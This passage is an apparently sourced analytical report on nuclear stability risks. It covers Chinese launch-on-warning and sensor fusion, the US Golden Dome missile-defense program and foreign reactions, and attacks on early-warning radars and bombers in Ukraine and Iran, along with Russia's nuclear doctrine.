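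They also find that Chinese specialists know about false alarms but treat them mostly as an engineering problem. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes errors in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Another group proposed combining several radar scans before reporting a target. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide.

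Other Chinese sources also prioritize speed. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the authors worried mainly about missing a real attack, while American military analysts worried more about false alarms. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, strongly emphasizes rapid response and contains very little about false alarms. More recently, the university praised the head of an office in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

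In 2021, however, a writer in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that raising the readiness of nuclear forces in all the major powers would produce more false alarms. Richter and Tom read his warning as indirect criticism of China's own posture. Xi has also agreed with an American president that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment rules out a machine that fires on its own, but it would not stop a person from acting on a false warning from a machine.

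Richter and Tom name three things that would suggest China does have a two-sensor rule:

1. Evidence that the combined result only advises operators and does not form the basis for a decision to launch.
2. Separate algorithms for each type of sensor, so that leaders receive independent assessments.
3. More discussion by political leaders of the danger of false alarms.

Richter and Tom found few of these signs in Chinese military writing. This supports their conclusion less than it first appears to, because China would probably keep the first two signs secret. The engineers may also have had missile defense in mind, since an interceptor needs combined data to distinguish a warhead from decoys. Richter and Tom acknowledge that nobody outside China can judge its safeguards with much confidence. The published research is good evidence that China could build a system that obscures which sensor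 detected what, but only modest evidence that it will let such a system decide whether an attack is real.

### How the response looks from Washington

American officials see a much larger Chinese nuclear force that is becoming able to launch faster. The Washington Times (2025) reported that leaders of US Strategic Command have called the buildup a "breakout" and "breathtaking" in speed and scale. It treated the launch-on-warning capability as a key disclosure in that year's Pentagon report. Some officials believe China wants parity with the United States or is preparing to use nuclear threats against its neighbors.

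Part of the alarm comes from the early warning counterstrike posture itself, which works only if the missiles are armed and the crews ready at all times. As long as China keeps its warheads in storage, American analysts might detect their movement to the missiles hours or days before a launch. With the missiles always armed, analysts would lose that sign, since a silo prepared to retaliate looks the same as one prepared to attack. Firing many missiles in quick succession is also useful for both retaliation and attack. In a crisis, the United States would have only minutes of warning, much less than before, and would have more reason to keep its own forces ready.

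Early warning counterstrike gives the United States less reason to attempt a first strike, because the strike would achieve less if China could launch its silo-based missiles before they were hit. But the same readiness makes an accidental war more likely, and the United States cannot prevent that by promising not to attack. It would have to trust Chinese software and Chinese officers whose procedures it does not know.

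If Chinese forces jammed American radar satellites to protect their launchers, the United States would lose sight of those launchers when it most wanted to know whether they were preparing to fire. China's own surveillance can also be seen as either offensive or defensive. The Department of Defense has counted more than 500 Chinese satellites capable of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and describes them as a way to find American aircraft carriers and guide long-range weapons. Chinese planners may see them as protection against an American attack.

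American estimates of China's arsenal have often been too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's figure for 2020 was in the low 200s. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the current projection of more than 1,000 by 2030 simply extends the growth of 2019 to 2023. They consider it feasible but uncertain, and they see no evidence that China will match the American arsenal. Both sides have reason to assume the worst, because American planners cannot see inside China's silos and Chinese planners cannot test American image-recognition software.

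These fears have already affected policy. According to Perry World House, American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough to deal with China's buildup were among the main obstacles to extending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in February 2026. Defense Priorities recommends that the United States avoid overreacting and spend its money on making its forces harder to destroy, which would not threaten China's. If Washington instead buys more warheads to cover the new silos and more satellites to follow the mobile launchers, it will give Chinese researchers much firmer evidence for the danger they have been writing about. Zhang expects the size of China's future arsenal to depend heavily on that choice.

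## Golden Dome and its sensor network

Golden Dome is a program to defend the United States against missile attack. President Donald Trump began it by executive order on 27 January 2025, under the name "Iron Dome for America". After leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the United States had built only a limited homeland defense, meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea or an accidental launch. The order, published in the Federal Register as *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), extended the goal to attacks by "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries, which in practice means Russia and China.

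Much of the order concerns interceptors, including weapons in orbit that would hit missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while their engines burn. It also calls for satellites to track ballistic missiles and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver. Another set of satellites, the "custody layer", would follow targets without losing them. The order does not specify these targets, but its next item is the ability to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch", so a Chinese or Russian planner could easily conclude that they include mobile launchers.

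### The satellites and the network

The US Space Force has bought the sensors in several orders. In July 2026 its Space Development Agency ordered 36 missile-tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion, according to *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion* (Dinner, 2026). Such satellites detect a missile by its heat and track it so that an interceptor can be guided to it.

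A second group of satellites will track aircraft. Satellites can detect low-flying bombers and cruise missiles that are beyond the horizon of a ground radar. Wolfe (2026) reported in *SpaceX Gets Nearly $4.2 Billion Nod From Space Force For Initial SB-AMTI* that SpaceX received nearly $4.2 billion in May 2026 to start building this group, two days after winning a nearly $2.3 billion contract for the main part of a military data network in space. The Space Force expects a first regional capability within two years and the full set of satellites by 2028, according to Aviation Week's *Space Force Expects Demonstrable AMTI Capability In Two Years*.

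A parked missile launcher is neither hot nor airborne, so neither kind of satellite would normally find one, but both could still help an attacker. Satellites that track aircraft could follow bombers that Russia had sent into the air to save them from destruction on the ground. Stassis (2026), in *SpaceX awarded $4 billion Space Force contract to track airborne threats*, described the purpose of the aircraft-tracking program as "tracking and targeting threats globally from space". Satellites that detect a launch also show where it came from, which could direct a strike at other launchers nearby. The network matters most, because a network that can send a missile's track to an interceptor within seconds can also send a launcher's coordinates to a bomber, whichever sensor found it.

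Battle management software would connect the sensors to the weapons. It would have to identify which detections belong to the same missile, predict the missile's path, choose an interceptor and pass on the order, all within minutes if the interceptor is to hit during the boost phase. Machine learning could help match faint detections from different satellites and distinguish warheads from decoys. Other tasks, such as predicting the path of a warhead coasting through space, need little AI because they can be done with ordinary physics.

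The program office has tested its command and control system several times, and its deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the system had "passed with flying colors", according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Officials have released few details, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the work AI would do or what a human operator would have to approve.

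### What exists by late 2026

Golden Dome is still mostly contracts, designs and tests. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, described two stages in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due in 2028, will mainly connect existing systems to defend against "rogue" states and against surprise attacks on a country's leaders (decapitation). The second, due in 2035, depends on technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

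The space-based interceptors are at an early stage. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in 2026. Some moved data from sensors to interceptors, and some demonstrated propulsion. Flight tests begin in 2027.

Congress provided about $24 billion for missile defense in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for the orbital interceptors, but later funding is uncertain. The Pentagon asked for another $17.1 billion for 2027 through a special budget bill, which the Senate majority leader now thinks is unlikely to pass. Senate appropriators have proposed adding $9.4 billion through the regular budget instead, according to DefenseScoop. Guetlein estimates the total cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that did everything in Trump's order. Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive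 Trump Presidency*, reported doubts that a program so closely tied to one president would continue after he leaves office.

### Why a shield can look offensive

An attacker without missile defenses has to destroy nearly every weapon its opponent could fire back. In the earlier example of 100 mobile launchers, a system that found each one independently with a probability of 95 percent had only a 0.6 percent chance of finding them all. If the attacker also has defenses that can stop any ten missiles, it needs to find only 90 of the launchers, and its chance of finding at least that many is about 99 percent.

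Real defenses would not stop exactly ten missiles and then fail. In the next example, the numbers are invented. The opponent has 300 warheads, and the defender has 60 interceptors that can reach them, each with a 70 percent chance of a hit. The defender spreads the interceptors as evenly as it can among the warheads.

| Warheads destroyed in a first strike | Warheads left | Intercepted on average | Arriving on average | Chance that none arrives |
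|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 42 | 258 | Practically zero |
| 80 percent | 60 | 42 | 18 | Practically zero |
| 90 percent | 30 | 27 | 3 | 6 percent |
| 95 percent | 15 | 14.9 | 0.1 | 89 percent |

This defense is nearly useless against a full attack, since 258 warheads would still get through and destroy the country. But if only 15 warheads survived a first strike and were launched in retaliation, it could fire four interceptors at each and would probably stop them all. An opponent may therefore conclude that the defense makes sense only as a supplement to a first strike.

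Surveillance and interceptors also strengthen each other. Raising the share of warheads destroyed in a first strike from 80 to 95 percent cuts the number that arrive by a factor of four without defenses, from 60 to 15, and by a factor of about 150 with them. A sensor network that supports both surveillance and interception is therefore more alarming than either capability alone.

The example overstates how well the attacker's defence would work. It assumes that interceptors fail independently, but a decoy that fools one of them will probably fool others. Even under that assumption, the attacker would have about a one in nine chance of losing at least one city, which few leaders would accept unless they believed that an attack on them was coming anyway.

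### Left of launch

"Left of launch" means disabling missiles before their crews can fire them, by physical attack, cyberattack or jamming. The term comes from a timeline read left to right, where events before the launch are to its left. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs the Building of the Iron Dome* (2025) lists "capabilities to defeat salvoes prior to launch" among the parts of the shield, along with satellites and orbital interceptors.

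From an American point of view, a missile about to be fired at an American city is a legitimate target a minute before launch as well as a minute after. Once a missile is in flight, it is clear that somebody fired it. To strike it before launch, the United States would need to know where it was and believe that its crew was about to fire. If that belief was wrong, the strike would be a first strike. The opponent also has no way to confirm that Washington would strike before launch only when an attack was imminent.

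The order does not limit this capability to use against North Korea or Iran. An attack before launch might remove most of the threat from a small arsenal, but it would leave Russia or China with many missiles. The rest of the shield would then have to stop those missiles, which is the sequence Beijing and Moscow describe.

### The joint statements of 2025 and 2026

In Moscow on 8 May 2025, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a statement on strategic stability. In the official English text, *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), they called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" and objected that it would encourage means for the "left-of-launch defeat of missile weapons". Without naming the United States, they also accused nuclear-armed states of acquiring weapons that were really for a first strike, with defenses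 to handle a "radically weakened retaliatory strike".

In a 2019 joint statement, China and Russia complained only briefly about American missile defense. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*, notes that their new criticism, aimed at Golden Dome, was much longer and more specific.

Russia and China repeated the complaint on 20 May 2026, when Putin visited Beijing. According to the Reuters translation carried by The Standard (2026), they described Golden Dome as a project to destroy all types of missiles in flight "and before they are launched", and called it an "obvious threat to strategic stability". They now treated attack before launch as part of the program's definition, rather than as a side effect. They also regretted the end of New START and condemned plans for preemptive strikes to "decapitate and disarm the enemy".

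The 2026 passage is one of many in a document of more than 11,000 words that also covers subjects such as film festivals and the protection of the Amur tiger. An unofficial translation, published as Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*, reaffirms the 2025 assessments, so the shorter treatment does not suggest that the two governments had become less concerned. The 2026 statement adds the charge that Golden Dome violates the aims of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, but not conventional interceptors.

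Both statements' passages on Golden Dome concentrate on weapons. They do not single out the tracking satellites or mention AI, which the statements discuss elsewhere as a subject for cooperation and arms talks. The statements are good evidence that Beijing and Moscow object to attacks on missiles before launch, but only indirect evidence that they fear the sensors. However, an attacker must find a mobile launcher on the ground before hitting it, and both statements criticize "kill chains", the sequence of steps from detecting a target to destroying it.

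### The American case

In his order, Trump presents the US program as a response to a threat that has grown over the past 40 years as powerful adversaries developed new missiles and defenses of their own. The House Republican Policy Committee cites Russian and North Korean long-range missiles, as well as two Chinese tests in 2021 of hypersonic missiles that flew at least partway around the world. Even a state that planned no attack would have good reason to want protection from these weapons.

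The order also makes it American policy to guarantee a secure second strike, a goal that fits deterrence as well as defense. Guetlein's priorities for 2028 are much narrower than the order's goals and concern attacks that others would have to start. If the first stage only connects existing interceptors, it will not let the United States survive a large Russian or Chinese attack.

Part of the difficulty is what the order seeks to protect. It asks for defenses against a "countervalue" attack, meaning an attack on cities and other things a society values, and for a list of places to defend from nuclear adversaries. Retaliation would fall on those places. Americans may see defending cities as a government's most basic duty, but it worries an opponent more than defending missile silos does, because it helps a country avoid retaliation rather than preserve its ability to strike back. Even a modest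 system raises this concern, since retaliation after a first strike would also be small.

### What Chinese and Russian analysts expect

CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* surveys Chinese and Russian reactions and finds that many analysts who call the program dangerous also doubt it will work. Chinese authors point to delays in earlier American weapons programs, industrial shortages, high government debt and possible quarrels with allies over costs. Andrei Kokoshin, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council, thinks the program depends on continued growth in American borrowing and on the political success of Trump's movement. Analysts in both countries question whether later presidents will pay for it.

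Chinese state media have openly discussed the technical doubts about Golden Dome. *China’s Responses to the U.S. “Golden Dome” Missile Defense Initiative* (Van Oudenaren, 2025) describes an article on a state-run news site about whether the system was a real threat or a "paper tiger". The article cited an American Physical Society study which found that stopping ten solid-fueled missiles would take 16,000 interceptors in orbit. So many are needed because satellites in low orbit keep moving, and very few are close enough to a launch site at any moment. The article also cited a former American official who expected 273 interceptors to succeed 96 percent of the time.

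The article's conclusion did not depend on which estimate was right. It argued that a working shield would upset the balance and that a useless one would still reveal American recklessness. This reasoning resembles the KGB's list of indicators, which had no entry for evidence of peaceful intent. But it also makes a reasonable political point, since funding a system can reveal what a government would like to do even if the system fails. CSIS concludes that what China infers from the program may matter at least as much as any technical result.

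Secrecy has made matters worse because analysts abroad have had to guess what the program includes. In 2025 the Pentagon forbade officials to discuss it, according to *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026). The Pentagon also refused the Congressional Budget Office's requests for briefings, the Arms Control Association reports. Writers in *World Affairs*, a magazine linked to China's foreign ministry, imagined a system that included cyber weapons and undersea surveillance. Trump's order mentions neither by name, though its reference to "non-kinetic capabilities" could include cyber weapons. With undersea surveillance, the system would threaten missile submarines as well as missiles on land.

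Aleksandr Ermakov, an analyst at a Moscow research institute, did not assume the worst from the lack of detail. He thought the Pentagon had released little because it had not finished its plans. From leaks, he inferred that the system might be meant to defeat attacks by North Korea or Iran and only reduce the damage from a Russian or Chinese one. Guetlein later announced something similar. Ermakov's analysis and the *World Affairs* paper were based on similarly incomplete information, so different prior beliefs about the United States probably account for much of the difference between them.

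### Genuine fear and diplomatic argument

China and Russia have used the 2025 statement as a diplomatic tool. They sent it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, *Communication from the Permanent Missions of the Russian Federation*, 2025). The Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation to the OPCW (2025) also forwarded it to the OPCW, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons and has no role in missile defense. China and Russia issued the 2026 statement only days after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" (Wang, *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*).

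China's and Russia's own programs also weaken their argument against Golden Dome. China has tested a missile interceptor, and Russia has long kept interceptors around Moscow, although Liang notes that neither has announced a defense of its whole territory. In 2025 the two governments pledged to promote a commitment not to be first to place weapons in space, but Russia reportedly plans to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. CSIS calls the Russian position "highly hypocritical". Van Oudenaren adds that Chinese critics of Golden Dome do not acknowledge that China's rapid missile buildup and its reluctance to join arms talks contributed to the problem.

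A state can fear a weapon and still build one like it, so hypocrisy does not show that Russia and China are inventing their fear of American missile defense. Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than statements. Russia has spent money since the early 2000s on weapons designed to get past American defenses. In 2017 China put economic pressure on South Korea for hosting an American missile defense system, despite assurances that it was aimed only at North Korea. Both cases predate Golden Dome and suggest a lasting concern about missile defense.

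Russian officials also have reasons to sound both worried and confident. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in May 2025 that Golden Dome "must be taken very seriously" but that Russian missiles could reliably break through any defense. If he was right, Russia does not face disarmament soon. Most plausibly, both governments worry about the capabilities the United States could combine by the late 2030s, and describe this possibility as a present threat because doing so helps them diplomatically.

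### Countermeasures

CSIS expects both countries mostly to expand programs they already have, which makes it hard to show that Golden Dome caused any particular weapon. Putin promised unconventional responses to American missile defense as early as 2000, and work on several of them followed the American withdrawal from the treaty in 2002.

Russian analysts have the most confidence in Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. A ballistic missile climbs into space on a path that satellites can track and computers can predict. A nuclear-powered cruise missile could in principle take a long detour around the defenses, and a torpedo would travel underneath them. Both are poorly suited to a surprise attack on American silos because they would take hours or days to arrive. As retaliatory weapons, they may be stabilizing in the narrow sense that they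 make Russia less afraid of losing its ability to strike back. But they would also add new ways to destroy cities, and their nuclear engines would create a risk of accidents in peacetime.

China will probably continue its nuclear buildup and concentrate on hypersonic weapons, which Chinese analysts think current American defenses would struggle to stop. It has also tested a fractional orbital bombardment system, which sends a weapon into orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circuit. Such a weapon can avoid the radars that watch the usual routes by approaching from an unexpected direction. China may want it to ensure retaliation, but a weapon that arrives with less warning would also suit an attack on American leaders, the danger Guetlein put first. Americans already cite China's 2021 tests to argue for the shield, and more tests would strengthen that argument.

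Kokoshin has also proposed that Russia improve its early warning and space surveillance. Better warning could reassure Moscow that no attack was under way, provided it did not cause more false alarms.

Other Russian analysts recommend attacking the sensors directly with anti-satellite weapons. Shooting down one satellite at a time would do little against a network of hundreds, while a nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many at once. Either kind of attack would also weaken American early warning. American leaders might then fear that a nuclear strike was next, even if Russia only wanted to protect its aircraft and cruise missiles in a conventional war.

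## Spy drones shot down, warning radars and bombers attacked

Since 2019, states have shot down a large surveillance drone, damaged early-warning radars and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers on the ground. None of these attacks led to nuclear use, although the drone shootdown nearly led to American strikes on Iran. The target's government could have read each attack as a step toward a worse one, so its reaction is evidence of how easily such fears lead to action.

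### An American drone near Iran

In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk surveillance drone. Iran claimed the drone had entered its airspace, which American officials disputed. Hersman and colleagues recount that the United States reportedly planned strikes on Iranian military facilities in response, and that President Trump apparently called them off at the last minute. Trump said publicly that a general had told him the strikes would kill about 150 people, which he called out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone.

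Iran had no nuclear weapons, but it had missiles and nuclear facilities that the United States might want to bomb, and it could not tell whether the drone was on a routine patrol or collecting targets. Iran's complaint was about its border, so the incident is only weak evidence that it took the drone for the start of an attack.

The lack of a crew may have made the shootdown more likely but retaliation less likely. Hersman and colleagues point out that a state risks less by sending a drone into a dangerous place, but that its opponent may also see less risk in shooting one down. Trump's explanation suggests that it was easier to hold back because nobody had died, an effect that researchers have also looked for in experiments. With a crew on board, or with another president, the same shootdown could have led to an exchange of strikes.

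### Acton's entanglement argument

The danger with a warning radar is that an opponent may attack it. Its presence alone provokes nobody, because it stays on its owner's territory. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy program at the Carnegie Endowment, analyzed the danger of attacks on entangled sensors, which serve both nuclear warning and conventional operations, in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018).

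In one of his examples, Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe, and American defenses are shooting them down. Russia attacks the early-warning system that alerts those defenses, and Washington mistakes this for preparation for a nuclear strike.

In a summary of the article, *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018), he describes three ways in which such an attack could make a war worse:

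- **Misinterpreted warning.** The United States wrongly concludes that its opponent is about to use nuclear weapons.
- **The damage-limitation window.** The United States plans to limit the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy missiles and intercepting the rest. If it starts to lose the sensors it needs for this, its leaders may feel they have to act before the chance is gone.
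- **Crisis instability.** Russia or China sees an American attack on its sensors as the first step toward disarming it. Its precautions, such as dispersing mobile launchers, then alarm Washington.

Some readers thought the second argument implied that the United States could disarm Russia or China. Acton added a preface saying it could not. He thinks leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they may not understand how badly it would work.

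Acton thinks nuclear threats or conventional strikes deep inside the attacker's country are more likely responses than nuclear use. Even such threats or strikes could widen a war that both sides had tried to limit. No two of these countries have fought such a war, so he bases his argument on how the sensors work and what the three militaries plan to do.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russian warning radars

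In May 2024 Ukraine attacked two of the radar sites that would warn Russia of a ballistic missile attack. According to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024), drones damaged at least one of the two radars at Armavir, in southern Russia, on 22 May. Four days later, another drone flew more than 1,100 miles to attack a radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan. Satellite images showed signs of fire around that site but no damage to the radar.

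Ukrainian officials said that both sites monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. This is partly plausible for Armavir. The United States had recently given Ukraine ballistic missiles with a range of 300 km, which Ukraine first used in April against an airfield in Crimea. Acton calculated that the Armavir radar could detect such missiles only over a narrow area that included Crimea, because the Earth's curvature blocked its view elsewhere. He added in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (Acton, 2024) that the missiles had been getting through while the radar was working, so Ukraine probably gained little by damaging it.

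Armavir is a fairly good example of entanglement, but the Orsk radar is not, because it covers the Middle East and western China and could not have helped Russia shoot down Ukrainian weapons. An attack with no clear conventional purpose should worry the target more. Asked why Ukraine had attacked a site so far away, a Ukrainian official replied that Russia had "switched all of its capabilities for war against Ukraine", according to a Washington Post article carried by the Anchorage Daily News (2024).

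Moscow could have concluded that Ukraine was only trying to help its missiles reach Crimea. It could also have expected Ukraine to attack more radars until Russia's warning coverage had real gaps. Most dangerously, it could have seen Washington behind the attacks, preparing for a nuclear war in case the conflict spread. Acton was certain that Washington had not ordered them, but thought senior Russian officials must at least have wondered whether it had.

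Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, publicly speculated on 25 May that the United States might have known about the attacks or directed them. On 3 June Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of irresponsibly failing to stop Ukraine.

Russia took no known nuclear step in response. Its nuclear forces were exercising near Ukraine, but Overt Defense's *Nuclear Tensions Simmer Following Nuclear Drills & Ukraine Radar Attack* (2024) describes the exercises as already under way when the drones hit Armavir. An observer who knew only that both happened in the same week could easily have mistaken the exercises for a reaction to the attack.

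American officials privately told Kyiv they were concerned about the radar attacks. One explained that Russia might believe it had become less able to detect a nuclear attack, even though the United States had no intention of launching one. But soon afterwards the Biden administration let Ukraine use American weapons against Russian units attacking from across the border. It evidently did not think the radar attacks had brought Russia close to nuclear use.

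### Russia's nuclear doctrine

When Ukraine attacked the radars, Russian doctrine already allowed nuclear use in response to conventional attacks on the systems that control nuclear forces. President Putin approved a revised doctrine on 19 November 2024, which the Russian Foreign Ministry published in English as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). One condition that makes nuclear use possible is enemy action against critical state or military infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces".

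An attack on an early-warning radar could fall under this clause, because Russia needs warning of incoming missiles to launch its own before they land. But losing one radar out of many might not disrupt retaliation. The doctrine doesn't mention radars or define disruption, and one of its stated principles is to keep opponents uncertain about when Russia would use nuclear weapons. Even if an attack meets one of the doctrine's conditions, the president decides how to respond.

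Other provisions bear on attacks like Ukraine's:

| Provision of the 2024 doctrine | Why it matters here |
|---|---|
| Russia treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part or supports it | Russia could hold the United States or Britain responsible for a Ukrainian attack |
| Nuclear use is possible after reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border | A large drone raid could qualify |
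| Nuclear use is possible after conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity | The 2020 version required a threat to the very existence of the state |

*Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, a paper from the Polish research institute PISM, interpreted the revision as an attempt to frighten NATO countries out of supporting Ukraine, not as a sign that nuclear use in the war had become more likely. Russia's actions after later Ukrainian attacks fit that interpretation.

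The United States has made a similar threat. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it would consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its warning or nuclear command systems by conventional means. Acton objected in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) that an enemy might attack a satellite to help it fight a conventional war, without killing anyone, and that few would believe the United States would start a nuclear war over it. The Biden administration did not repeat the threat, but it did not rule out a nuclear response.

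### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian airbases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), trucks carried 117 drones close to the bases in wooden containers with roofs that opened by remote control. The SBU had planned the operation for 18 months and targeted five bases, but the munitions meant for one exploded on the way.

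Janes concluded from videos and satellite images that the drones had destroyed 12 aircraft, damaged two and possibly damaged eight more. Seven of the destroyed aircraft were Tu-95MS heavy bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons, and four were shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers. The Financial Times estimated that Russia lost about 20 percent of its operational long-range aircraft, while CSIS cites experts who thought Ukraine might have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of the operational strategic bombers. The estimates probably differ partly because they include different aircraft and assume different numbers could fly before the attack.

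AI had a small part in the operation. According to the SBU, some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". The drones' autopilot, open-source software popular with hobbyists, can follow a planned route without machine learning. Janes thinks human operators probably steered most of the drones to their targets over mobile phone networks. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that Ukraine trained the AI on old Russian aircraft in museums so that the drones would hit weak spots.

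Ukraine could find the bombers without AI. In *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025), nuclear policy expert Maxim Starchak explains that only four Russian airfields could serve as permanent bases for the heavy bombers. The aircraft stood close together in the open, and a commercial satellite photographed some of them three days before the attack. New START permitted hangars as long as they did not hinder inspection, but Russia had not built any.

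There is little sign that foreign intelligence agencies helped. American and British officials said they had not known about the attack in advance. Russian military bloggers blamed Britain, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, and some claimed that British specialists controlled Ukraine's military intelligence directorate. But a different agency, the SBU, carried out the attack.

Russia had been using these bombers to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine, and one video showed a drone flying beneath a cruise missile already mounted on a bomber's wing. This use explains the attack much more simply than the idea that it was a test of how to destroy Russia's nuclear forces without using missiles, though Moscow could in principle have seen it that way. Losing several bombers also did little to Russia's ability to retaliate, because heavy bombers make up only 12 to 13 percent of its nuclear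 delivery vehicles, according to Starchak.

Under its 2024 nuclear doctrine, Moscow could have argued either that the attack met the conditions for nuclear use or that it did not. The bombers belonged to Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia could have accused the West of supporting the attack. But the clause on massed drones applies only if they cross the Russian border, and these drones had taken off inside Russia.

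Russian officials reacted angrily but committed to little. Ryabkov urged London and Washington to stop further escalation. Some bloggers wanted Russia to demand surrender under threat of nuclear attack, but the government did not. Putin told Trump that Russia would have to respond. In public remarks the same day, he accused Kyiv of terrorism over deadly bridge bombings and did not mention the airfields, according to The Moscow Times (2025). When reporters asked what the response would be, his spokesman said only that it would come "as and when our military deems it appropriate".

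Within a week of the attack on its bombers, Russia launched a large missile and drone attack on Ukraine. The Russian defense ministry called it retaliation for Ukrainian "terrorist acts", but Russia had carried out many such attacks before, so it is hard to say how much the loss of the bombers contributed. Russia and Ukraine still held talks in Istanbul the day after the bombers were attacked, and Putin met Trump in Alaska in August, as Global Voices' *How the impact of ‘Operation Spiderweb’ is reshaping Russia's war on Ukraine* (2025) recounts.

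The longer-term effects may be more serious. Starchak warns that Russia may make up for the lost bombers with other nuclear weapons that nobody can inspect. This worry has grown since New START expired.

### Warning radars in the Iran war

Iran attacked American and allied radars soon after its war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. ABC News' *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (2026) identified at least 10 radar sites that Iranian drones or missiles had hit, based on satellite images and verified videos. One site, in Qatar, had a large AN/FPS-132 early-warning radar, apparently the only one in the region, from a deal reportedly worth $1.1 billion. Ground photographs published in April and reproduced by The Aviationist (2026) suggested more damage than the satellite images had shown.

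Iran had an obvious conventional reason to attack the radars, which was to get its missiles past American and Gulf defenses. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, said that losing one of the smaller radars in the region left the defenses only "partially blinded", because other radars could provide much of the missing coverage. In the United Arab Emirates, about 5 percent of Iranian missiles and drones got through until 9 March and about 25 percent on 10 March. The damage to the radars may explain the increase, but the government then stopped publishing full figures.

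The United States announced in 2018 that it might consider nuclear retaliation for an attack on its warning systems. But it had little reason to fear that Iran was clearing the way for a nuclear strike, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States also had satellites to watch for Russian and Chinese launches. It was already bombing Iran, so it could respond without starting a new kind of war.

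Ukraine has continued to attack radars. In November 2026 it struck one in the Smolensk region that Russia had turned toward Ukraine to detect ballistic missiles, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Turned MRIK-VKO Radar Station Toward Ukraine Before DIU Strike* (2026), a Ukrainian report. Nothing ties that radar to Russia's nuclear warning network. But if Russia did turn it, Ukraine had a conventional reason to attack it, which it did not have at Orsk.

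### Why nobody used nuclear weapons

Neither Ukraine nor Iran could follow an attack on a radar with a nuclear first strike. For Russia to fear a first strike, it had to believe that the United States was using Ukraine to prepare for one. It could check that belief against other evidence, such as whether American bombers and submarines were getting ready for war.

How alarming the loss of a radar is also depends on how likely somebody was to attack it for other reasons. Let p be the chance, before the attack, that a nuclear first strike is coming, and q the chance that someone would attack the radar even if it were not. If a first strike would certainly begin with an attack on the radar, then once the attack has happened the chance becomes

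p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q).

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Chance of a first strike before the radar attack | After it, if an ordinary attack was likely (q = 50%) | After it, if an ordinary attack was unlikely (q = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 84% |

A conventional role therefore makes a sensor more likely to be attacked but makes the attack less alarming, provided that the country attacked knows about that role and thinks it explains the attack. This weakens the entanglement argument somewhat. The attack on Armavir was close to the top left of the table. The attack on Orsk was further to the right, though Moscow could also attribute it to a country at war hitting whatever it could reach.

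Moscow could also wait and see because it had other sensors. Acton thought that, because of them, the 2024 attacks had probably not reduced the performance of Russia's warning system by much. Waiting would have been much riskier if the damaged radar had been its only source of warning.

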